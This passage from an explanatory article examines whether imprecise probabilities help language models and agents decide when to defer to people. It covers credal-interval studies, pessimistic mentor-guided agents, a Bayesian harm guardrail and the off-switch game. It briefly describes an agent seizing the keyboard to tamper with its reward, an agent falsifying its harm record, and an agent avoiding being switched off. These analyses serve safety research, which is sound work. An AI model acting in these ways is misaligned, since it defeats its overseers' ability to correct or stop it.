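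No penalty based on outcomes can make honest probability intervals the best report, so training is unlikely to have taught a model how wide its intervals should be. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they have to assume the model understands the prompt and that its replies are roughly rational. Researchers have to test whether the widths contain useful information.

### A puzzle with known ambiguity

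The first test used a puzzle in which ambiguity and ignorance could be varied separately. GPT-5 mini, a smaller version of OpenAI's GPT-5, saw examples of a rule for changing words and had to apply it to a new word. The rule moved each letter 13 places along the alphabet and then moved the last letter to the front, which turns APPLE into RNCCY. In the examples, each letter of the result also had some chance of appearing in lower case. Raising that chance made the task more ambiguous, while giving more examples reduced the model's ignorance of the rule.

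With 80 examples, raising the chance of lower case steadily lowered the model's ordinary confidence but hardly changed the interval width. With the chance held at 25%, adding examples reduced the model's errors and narrowed its intervals at a similar rate, but its ordinary confidence stayed low. The interval width therefore behaved as a measure of epistemic uncertainty should, while ordinary confidence mixed epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty.

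However, the scoring makes the single number look worse than it was. The researchers ignored capitals when marking answers, so RNCCY and RnCCY both counted as right. But even with perfect knowledge of the rule, the most likely exact spelling of a five-letter result has a probability of only 0.75⁵, or 24%. If the model was estimating the probability of an exact spelling, its low confidence was reasonable. Telling it to ignore capitals might have fixed the problem without an interval.

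Yang and colleagues used the same puzzle to build a credal set from several language models. GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano each gave a probability to every answer on a shared list, and the lowest and highest probabilities for each answer formed its interval. Interval width separated right answers from wrong ones much better than the average of the three probabilities. The average was again at a disadvantage, because a right answer in an unusual mix of upper and lower case should have a very low probability. The three models come from one developer and may share errors, as the adapters did. *The Geometry of Creative Variability*, by Garces Arias, Rodemann and Heumann, built credal sets from stories by four language models. It measured how well the stories matched the variety of human writing, a task with no right answers, so it did not test when to defer.

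### Real questions

The main test for deferral used GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Yang and colleagues drew 200 questions from each of three collections and repeated each experiment five times. MMLU-Pro contains difficult multiple-choice questions. MAQA and AmbigQA contain open questions, and the researchers kept only those with a single right answer. The table gives the AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones, with the standard deviation over the repeats. In the "four answers" column, the model listed four possible answers with probabilities, and the score was the top answer's probability.

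| Model and questions | One probability | Four answers | Prompted interval | Range of five replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, MMLU-Pro | 0.859 ± 0.019 | 0.873 ± 0.014 | 0.862 ± 0.008 | 0.880 ± 0.012 |
| GPT-5, MAQA | 0.758 ± 0.019 | 0.767 ± 0.009 | 0.771 ± 0.006 | 0.775 ± 0.007 |
| GPT-5, AmbigQA | 0.776 ± 0.014 | 0.767 ± 0.014 | 0.771 ± 0.004 | 0.793 ± 0.013 |
| Gemini, MMLU-Pro | 0.733 ± 0.022 | 0.765 ± 0.023 | 0.786 ± 0.029 | 0.747 ± 0.020 |
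| Gemini, MAQA | 0.689 ± 0.026 | 0.703 ± 0.029 | 0.730 ± 0.009 | 0.698 ± 0.020 |
| Gemini, AmbigQA | 0.669 ± 0.021 | 0.670 ± 0.009 | 0.713 ± 0.019 | 0.598 ± 0.047 |

For GPT-5, the prompted interval was no better than a single probability. The differences ranged from −0.004 to 0.013, less than the variation between repeats. For Gemini, the interval improved on the single probability by 0.04 to 0.05 on all three collections, more than that variation. But part of this gain may come from having the model consider several answers. The four-answer prompt also does this, and the interval improved on it by only 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04. Of these gains, only the 0.04 on AmbigQA clearly exceeds the variation between repeats.

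The range of five replies had the opposite pattern. It had the highest AUROC of the four methods on every collection for GPT-5, with a clear lead over the four-answer prompt on AmbigQA, but it was the worst by 0.07 for Gemini on the same questions. Because the method uses five replies per question, the matching control would be their average, as with the adapters, but the study doesn't include that control for these questions.

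The standard deviations may also understate the uncertainty. If the repeats used the same 200 questions, they don't show how much the result depends on which questions were drawn. With 50 wrong answers among 200, an AUROC of 0.70 has a standard error of about 0.04 from the draw of questions alone. Comparing two methods on the same questions removes some of this error, but a lead of 0.02 is still weak evidence.

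Yang and colleagues ranked the answers by interval width, which overlaps with the information in a single probability. An interval that starts at 0.95 can't be wider than 0.05, so a confident answer always has a narrow interval. To find out whether giving a second probability helps, one would also have to rank the answers by the midpoint or the lower probability. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a user can't tell from these results whether it is safe to let the model answer when its stated lower probability is 0.75.

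### People, longer answers and stronger models

Neither study passed a question to a person. On CoQA, Gemma's best answer was right 78% of the time overall and 96% of the time when it committed, so it was right on about 62% of the questions where it withheld an answer. A person would have to beat 62% by enough to justify consulting them. Most readers could do so with the right passage, but with a corrupted one they would be no better off than the model unless they could look for the correct passage. The value of deferring therefore depends on what the person can find out, so an experiment would have to record what information they had access to. Both credal studies relied mainly on rankings, whereas even the simpler scalar tests usually score a model against a stated penalty, as *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) does.

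The meaning-level rule would almost never commit to an answer as long as a report or a computer program, because the probability of any one wording shrinks with each token. The written answers in the adapter study had at most 32 tokens. If an adapter gives each token of its preferred answer a probability of 0.95, a 14-token answer has a probability of about 0.49 and a 32-token answer about 0.19. Adding up the probabilities of different wordings helps, but the search keeps only eight unfinished answers at a time, and a report or program can have far more acceptable wordings than that. The rule is already slow on short answers. It takes 12 to 24 seconds per CoQA question, compared with two or three for a method that samples 16 answers from a single model and groups them by meaning.

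In tasks with many steps, a system has to decide at each step whether to defer. In experiments by Lin and colleagues, averaging results over whole tasks hid overconfidence that appeared only in the later steps. They also argue that a system in the middle of a task needs to know whether intervening now would change the outcome, which is different from knowing the chance of failure. Neither credal study measured intervals in tasks of this kind.

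By late 2026, all the models in both studies were well behind the strongest ones. Better models make fewer mistakes on questions like these, which leaves fewer to detect with any score. On OpenBookQA, with Gemma and its adapters, the credal score already let through only one wrong answer in 400, and the average let through two. To compare the methods on current models, researchers would need questions that those models still get wrong fairly often.

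## Agents that ask for help when plausible models disagree

In the running example, a wrong diagnosis loses 3 points but doesn't affect the next patient. When an agent takes many steps in one environment, the effects of a mistake may carry over to later steps. Lin and colleagues observe that agents built on language models make mistakes early, confidently and irreversibly, so a check on the final result comes too late. Learning by trial and error is dangerous in such settings, because an agent might have to cause a disaster to find out which actions lead to one. Several researchers have therefore designed agents that keep a set of plausible models, guard against the worst of them and hand some steps to a person.

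### Planning for the worst plausible world

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that seeks reward and can defer to a mentor, such as a human expert. The agent has a list of world-models, each of which predicts the observations and rewards that follow any series of actions. It gives each model a prior weight and updates the weights by Bayes' rule. It then takes the most probable models in order until their total weight exceeds a chosen threshold β. Suppose four models have weights of 0.60, 0.25, 0.12 and 0.03, and β is 0.95. The top two add up to 0.85 and the top three to 0.97, so the agent keeps three.

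The agent values each plan by its lowest expected reward under any of these models, and prefers the plan with the highest value. This is the maximin rule applied to whole plans. The table compares two treatment plans on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Plan | Model 1 (0.60) | Model 2 (0.25) | Model 3 (0.12) | Model 4 (0.03) | Average | Lowest of models 1–3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual treatment | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.56 | 0.5 |
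| New treatment | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.1 |

A Bayesian would choose the new treatment and the pessimistic agent the usual one.

To decide whether to defer, the agent randomly draws one world-model and one model of the mentor, according to their weights, and calculates the reward that mentor would earn in that world. It defers if this reward exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random positive margin. For example, if the margin is drawn uniformly between 0 and 2, and the mentor's value is 0.8 against the agent's 0.5, the agent defers with probability 15%. It always defers if its best worst-case value is 0. Deferring also lets the agent see the results of actions that it would be too pessimistic to try.

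The main safety theorem concerns events that have never happened, such as a new kind of accident. The designers don't have to describe the event or even know about it. With probability at least

1 − (1 − β)/(*cw*),

the agent will never be the one to cause the event for the first time, although the mentor may cause it. Here *w* is the prior weight of the true world-model. The product *cw* is the prior weight of a "disaster" model, which matches the true one until the event happens and predicts zero reward forever afterwards.

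The proof works because nothing the agent observes before the event can distinguish these two models, so the ratio of their weights stays the same until then. As long as the disaster model stays in the set, any plan that would cause the event at the next step has a worst-case value of 0. The agent therefore picks another plan, or defers if every plan has a worst-case value of 0. The disaster model can drop out only if misleading evidence also greatly lowers the true model's weight. This is unlikely, since the probability that the true model's weight ever falls to a hundredth of its starting value is at most 1%.

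The guarantee may require extreme pessimism. If the true model has a prior weight of 1% and the disaster model has a thousandth of that, a 99% guarantee needs a β of 0.9999999. Letting the mentor make all the decisions at first would help, because it would raise the true model's weight before the agent takes over.

Cohen and Hutter also prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as its mentor and that the probability of deferring falls to zero, but they give no limit on how long this takes. The proofs assume that the agent's list of world-models includes both the true model and the disaster model, and that the mentor's real policy is among the mentor-models. Computing the weights is infeasible unless the list is very simple. The safety theorem applies to any new event, so enough pessimism would also stop the agent from causing new events that are harmless or beneficial.

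A pessimistic agent can still behave differently from its mentor. Suppose the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between two actions, heads with a reward of 1 and tails with a reward of 0.5. However large β is, the agent eventually chooses heads more than half the time. That is an improvement here, but an operator who wanted the mentor's exact behaviour would not get it.

Cohen and Hutter argue informally that pessimism could also discourage an agent from tampering with its reward. Suppose an operator types the reward into a computer. One world-model equates the reward with the number typed, and another with the operator's satisfaction. A Bayesian agent might gain by seizing the keyboard to find out which model is right. A pessimistic agent with both models in its set would give this plan the low value that the satisfaction model predicts.

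### Copying a person and asking with the leftover probability

The agent in Cohen, Hutter and Nanda's *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021) learns without rewards. It only tries to act as its mentor would, for example when corresponding with a company's clients, where nobody can restart a damaged relationship. It considers a set of policies instead of world-models, and each policy gives the probability that the mentor would take each action in a given situation. The agent ranks the policies by weight and keeps one if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of that policy and all those ranked above it. With weights of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10 and an α of 0.2, the agent keeps the first two policies and drops the third, because 0.10 is less than 0.2 times the total weight of 1.

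Each action then gets the lowest probability that any remaining policy gives it. These lower probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the chance that the agent asks the mentor to choose. Suppose an agent is adjusting a patient's medication:

| Action | Policy 1 | Policy 2 | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the dose | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Raise the dose | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
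| Stop the drug | 0 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Ask the mentor | – | – | 0.20 |

The agent never stops the drug by itself, because the mentor would never do so under policy 1. If policy 2 is correct, the mentor stops the drug in 20% of the cases she receives, so the overall probability of stopping is 4% instead of 20%.

Randomness in the mentor's behavior doesn't by itself make the agent ask for help. If both policies gave each of the three actions a probability of 1/3, the lower probabilities would add up to 1 and the agent would never ask, even though nobody could predict the mentor's choice. A rule that deferred when the average prediction had high entropy would ask every time. The agent therefore responds to epistemic uncertainty, as a threshold on ensemble disagreement would. Unlike such a threshold, it also avoids any action that even one plausible policy rules out when it acts without asking.

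Let *w* now be the prior weight of the mentor's true policy. Cohen and colleagues prove that the true policy stays in the set forever with probability at least 1 − α/*w*. While it stays there, the agent is no more likely to take an action by itself than the mentor would be to take it. The probability of asking also shrinks over time, because the expected sum of the cubes of this probability over all steps is finite. Another theorem limits the probability of a bad event, however severe, that would be very unlikely if the mentor chose every action. It assumes that the environment reacts to an action in the same way whoever chooses it.

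That last theorem shows that this kind of safety is possible in principle, but its bound is too weak for an operator to use to certify a system. Suppose there are three actions and 1,000 steps, *w* is 1% and α is 0.01%, so the true policy stays in the set with 99% probability. The bound on the bad event's probability is then below 1 only if the event's probability under the mentor is less than 10 to the power of minus 8 million.

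A small simulation went much better. The mentor recommends restaurants to three fussy clients by setting four yes-or-no features, such as whether the restaurant has a Michelin star. For each client and feature, the mentor chooses "yes" with a probability of 1/3, 2/3 or 1, which gives 531,441 possible policies. A client quits if the evidence favours some other set of probabilities over the right one by more than 100 to 1. Over 20 runs with α at 10⁻¹⁴, the agent asked for help an average of about 487 times in 32,768 steps, and no client quit. Clients want a recommendation in three-eighths of the steps, so the agent asked for help on about 4% of requests.

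After 1,000 steps of one run, policies in the set gave one recommendation probabilities from 11% to 44%, and the agent cautiously used the lowest, 11%. But the agent's list included the true policy by design, and the experiment had no comparison with an agent that averaged the policies and asked for help equally often.

### Blocking actions that might be harmful

The same idea can restrict an agent without choosing its actions. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a separate guardrail that estimates the probability that an action will cause harm and blocks the action if the estimate is above a limit. The paper compares the guardrail to a committee of wise people, one of whom has the correct theory, although nobody knows which. The true risk is therefore no greater than the committee's highest estimate. The guardrail uses only theories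 that are plausible given the evidence.

It can put an upper bound on the probability of harm in two ways. If the observations are independent draws from one unchanging source, it can use the estimate from the theory with the largest product of weight and probability of harm. After enough data, the true probability of harm is no higher than this estimate, but the proof doesn't show how much data is enough. The second method, which allows for changing conditions, keeps the same kind of set as the imitation learner and uses the highest estimate in it. If α is below δ times the true theory's prior weight, then with probability at least 1 − δ this estimate is never too low.

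Suppose three theories have weights of 0.70, 0.26 and 0.04 and give an action a 0.1%, 2% and 90% chance of causing harm.

| Method | Estimated risk |
|---|---|
| Average over all three theories | 4.2% |
| Highest in the set, α = 0.05 | 2% |
| Highest in the set, α = 0.03 | 90% |
| Theory with the largest weight × harm | 90% |

With a limit of 3%, the guardrail that uses a set with α at 0.05 permits the action, while one that uses the Bayesian average blocks it. A worst case over a set can therefore be less cautious than an average, because the set excludes the alarming theory once its weight is too low, while the average still includes it.

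Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails in 10,000 episodes of a simple game. In each episode, the agent could choose among ten actions, each with ten features that were either present or absent. A hidden list determined which features counted towards the reward, so there were 1,024 possible theories. An action's reward was the number of listed features it had, plus random noise, and a reward above a certain threshold caused an explosion that ended the episode. The agent favoured actions with high expected rewards, so its goal conflicted with safety.

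With α near 1, the guardrail based on a set rarely blocked anything, and explosions were frequent. With α near 0, it blocked almost everything, so there were few explosions but also little reward. At intermediate values, it balanced reward and safety about as well as the guardrail based on the average, sometimes with more explosions and less reward and sometimes the reverse. The method that uses the largest product of weight and harm was as conservative as a set with a low α. Unlike the average, the set offers a guarantee, but a 95% guarantee in this game requires an α below about 0.00005, because each theory starts with a weight of 1/1,024.

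The limit on risk matters as much as the method. Even a guardrail that used the true theory allowed many explosions when its limit was a 10% risk per step, because 25 steps at that risk give a 93% chance of at least one explosion.

Bengio and colleagues also consider an agent that tampers with the record of harm. The theories "harm has occurred" and "the record shows harm" make identical predictions until the recording fails, so until then a set with a small enough α will probably contain both. If tampering counts as harm under the first theory, the guardrail can block the first attempt. After a successful attempt, the evidence would favour the wrong theory. They list other problems as open, including how to limit excessive caution and how to stop an agent from finding loopholes in a learned guardrail.

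### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when an agent would choose to leave a decision to a person, whereas a guardrail takes the decision away from the agent. In the game, a robot wants to do what is best for a person but is unsure what she wants. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while she decides whether to allow it. Let *U* be the action's value to her, and let switching off be worth 0. If she never errs, she allows the action when *U* is positive and stops it when *U* is negative, so waiting is worth *U* or 0, whichever is higher.

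*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) discusses an example in which an assistant considers booking a hotel for its user. If the assistant thinks the booking's value is equally likely to be anywhere from −40 to 60, booking at once is worth 10 on average. Asking is worth 18, because there is a 60% chance that she approves, and the average value is then 30. If the range is −10 to 90, booking is worth 40 and asking 40.5, so asking is only slightly better.

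A credal set changes nothing in this basic game. Waiting yields the higher of *U* and 0, so it is at least as good as the alternatives under every distribution in the set. Maximin, maximality and E-admissibility all permit waiting, as does maximizing expected utility with a single distribution. Even a robot with a single distribution strictly prefers waiting if that distribution gives some probability to both positive and negative values of *U*.

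Imprecision can matter once asking lowers the payoff. Suppose an action is worth 10 if it turns out well and −10 if it turns out badly, and asking reduces the payoff by 1. If *p* is the probability of the good outcome, acting is worth 20*p* − 10 and asking is worth 10*p* − 1. Asking is better than acting when *p* is below 0.90.

| Option | *p* = 0.84 | *p* = 0.91 | *p* = 0.98 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act | 6.8 | 8.2 | 9.6 |
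| Ask | 7.4 | 8.1 | 8.8 |

An agent that uses the single probability 0.91 acts. An agent that uses the interval from 0.84 to 0.98 asks if it follows maximin, because the worst-case expected value is 7.4 for asking and 6.8 for acting. Under minimax regret it acts, because its maximum regret is 0.8 for asking and 0.6 for acting. E-admissibility permits either choice. The interval therefore leads the agent to ask only when combined with a cautious rule such as maximin. A Bayesian agent whose prior gave 0.89 instead of 0.91 would also ask.

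People also make mistakes, and a maximin agent may bypass a person whose reliability is uncertain, just as the diagnostic system bypassed doctors with short records. Unreliable communication alone can also make asking the worse choice. In the hotel example with values from −10 to 90, asking becomes worse than booking if the assistant mishears yes as no, or no as yes, more than about 1.2% of the time. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* similarly concludes that an agent that knows things the person doesn't may do better to avoid being switched off, even when she is perfectly rational, because she can stop an action that she would have approved if she had known what the agent knows.

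Neth warns that agents with imprecise probabilities may turn down free information and so may not defer. As with the radiologist's second opinion, this problem arises only if the agent makes the final decision itself, and in the basic game it doesn't.

An ordinary second-order distribution can give a robot enough uncertainty to make it defer, without imprecise probabilities. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) ran 1,000 simulations in which a robot learned a person's preferences from 30 comparisons that contained errors. A robot that used only its best estimate of the person's preferences never deferred. Robots that used any of three approximations to a Bayesian posterior did defer, and the choice of approximation made little difference. Benavoli and colleagues also studied people who can't tell two options apart or who have several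 conflicting aims. In these cases, deferring has a set of possible values, which the robot compares using rules that correspond to maximality and E-admissibility. They again concluded that a robot needs some uncertainty about an error-prone person's preferences if it is to defer.

Designers could deliberately widen the set so that the agent asks more, but this may make the agent less useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues examined the equivalent for a single distribution by making a robot more uncertain than its evidence justified. Its incentive to wait increased, but beyond a certain point it became less useful to the person. The loss was greater when the robot had more actions to choose from, because it got worse at picking which one to propose.

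### Keeping the truth in the set

The theorems about mentors and guardrails all require the true model to be on the agent's list. Otherwise, the models can all agree and still be wrong, as the members of an ensemble can. If every policy in the imitation learner's set gives the same probabilities, the learner never asks for help, even if the mentor would do something else. It also never discovers the mistake, because it learns about the mentor only from the steps it hands over. Cohen and colleagues accept that no computer model of a person will be exactly right. They think a close approximation would plausibly be enough, but they have not proved it.

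A longer list is more likely to include the true model, but it also divides the prior weight among more models. With a million equally weighted models instead of the game's 1,024, a 95% guarantee would need an α below 0.00000005. A smaller α lets in more models, so the agent asks more often or the guardrail blocks more actions. Evidence eventually removes many of the false models, but only those whose predictions about the agent's observations differ from the true model's. A false model that differs from the true one only about an accident that hasn't happened can stay in the set indefinitely. Keeping models that haven't been ruled out protects the agent from real dangers it hasn't yet encountered, but also makes it avoid imaginary ones.

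These sets also depend on a prior, because the agent selects the theories in them using a Bayesian posterior. Suppose the evidence favours a reassuring theory over an alarming one by 50 to 1, and α is 0.05. If both theories start with equal weight, the alarming one ends with a weight of 2% and drops out of the set. If the alarming theory starts with 80%, it ends with 7% and stays in. A designer who turned to sets to avoid an arbitrary prior therefore has to justify both the prior and α. Using several priors, or a cut-off based only on how well each theory fits the evidence, would be closer to the original argument for credal sets, but the theorems above would then need new proofs.

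A defender of these agents can reply that they are meant to use priors, and that their purpose is to guarantee something about the true model, whichever it is. Averaging over the models guarantees only good results on average over the prior. The value of the stronger guarantee depends on how bad the worst mistakes are. When those mistakes are limited and have known penalties, a Bayesian agent with a reasonable prior may be just as safe, as in the simulated driving task.

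### Hypotheses that leave details open

Vanessa Kosoy and others developed infra-Bayesianism to relax the requirement that at least one of an agent's models describe the world completely. Each hypothesis is a set of possible environments, and the agent judges a plan by its worst result within the set. For example, a hypothesis might specify how a drug affects patients but leave open what other doctors will do. The real environment then has to match only what the hypothesis specifies.

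*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) explains how such an agent updates. After an observation, the agent adds the value it would have obtained in the cases that the observation ruled out to its total for each distribution. The earlier example of the unstudied marker shows why this helps. A maximin system that judged each patient afresh after the scan deferred on everyone. For a patient with the marker, the infra-Bayesian agent also counts the value it would have obtained by answering for patients without it. Answering then gives a total of 0.20 per patient whatever the marker means, while deferring could give as little as −0.18. The agent therefore answers, as it would have planned to do before the scan.

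Aryal and colleagues built the first working agent of this kind, for problems with a few possible outcomes and no changing state. It had lower worst-case regret than standard reinforcement learners in an environment where part of the uncertainty had no probabilities. It also made the best choice in Newcomb's problem, where the payoff depends on a prediction of the agent's choice. The agent did not have the option to ask a person for help in these experiments.

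Other work studies how quickly such agents can learn. In *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024), each action has a credal set of outcome distributions, and the actual distribution can change arbitrarily within that set at each step. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) measures regret against the worst-case value of the true hypothesis, and acknowledges that this is an easier target than the best hypothesis in hindsight.

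Suppose a true hypothesis allows action A to give an average reward between 0.3 and 0.9, and action B between 0.4 and 0.5. Regret is then measured against 0.4, the better of the two worst cases. If A always gives 0.9 and B always gives 0.4, an agent that always chooses B has no regret by this measure, although it gets 0.5 less than it could at every step. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) points out that more specific hypotheses reduce this problem. If the agent's list also includes the hypothesis that A always gives 0.9, an agent with low regret on every hypothesis must average about 0.9 here.
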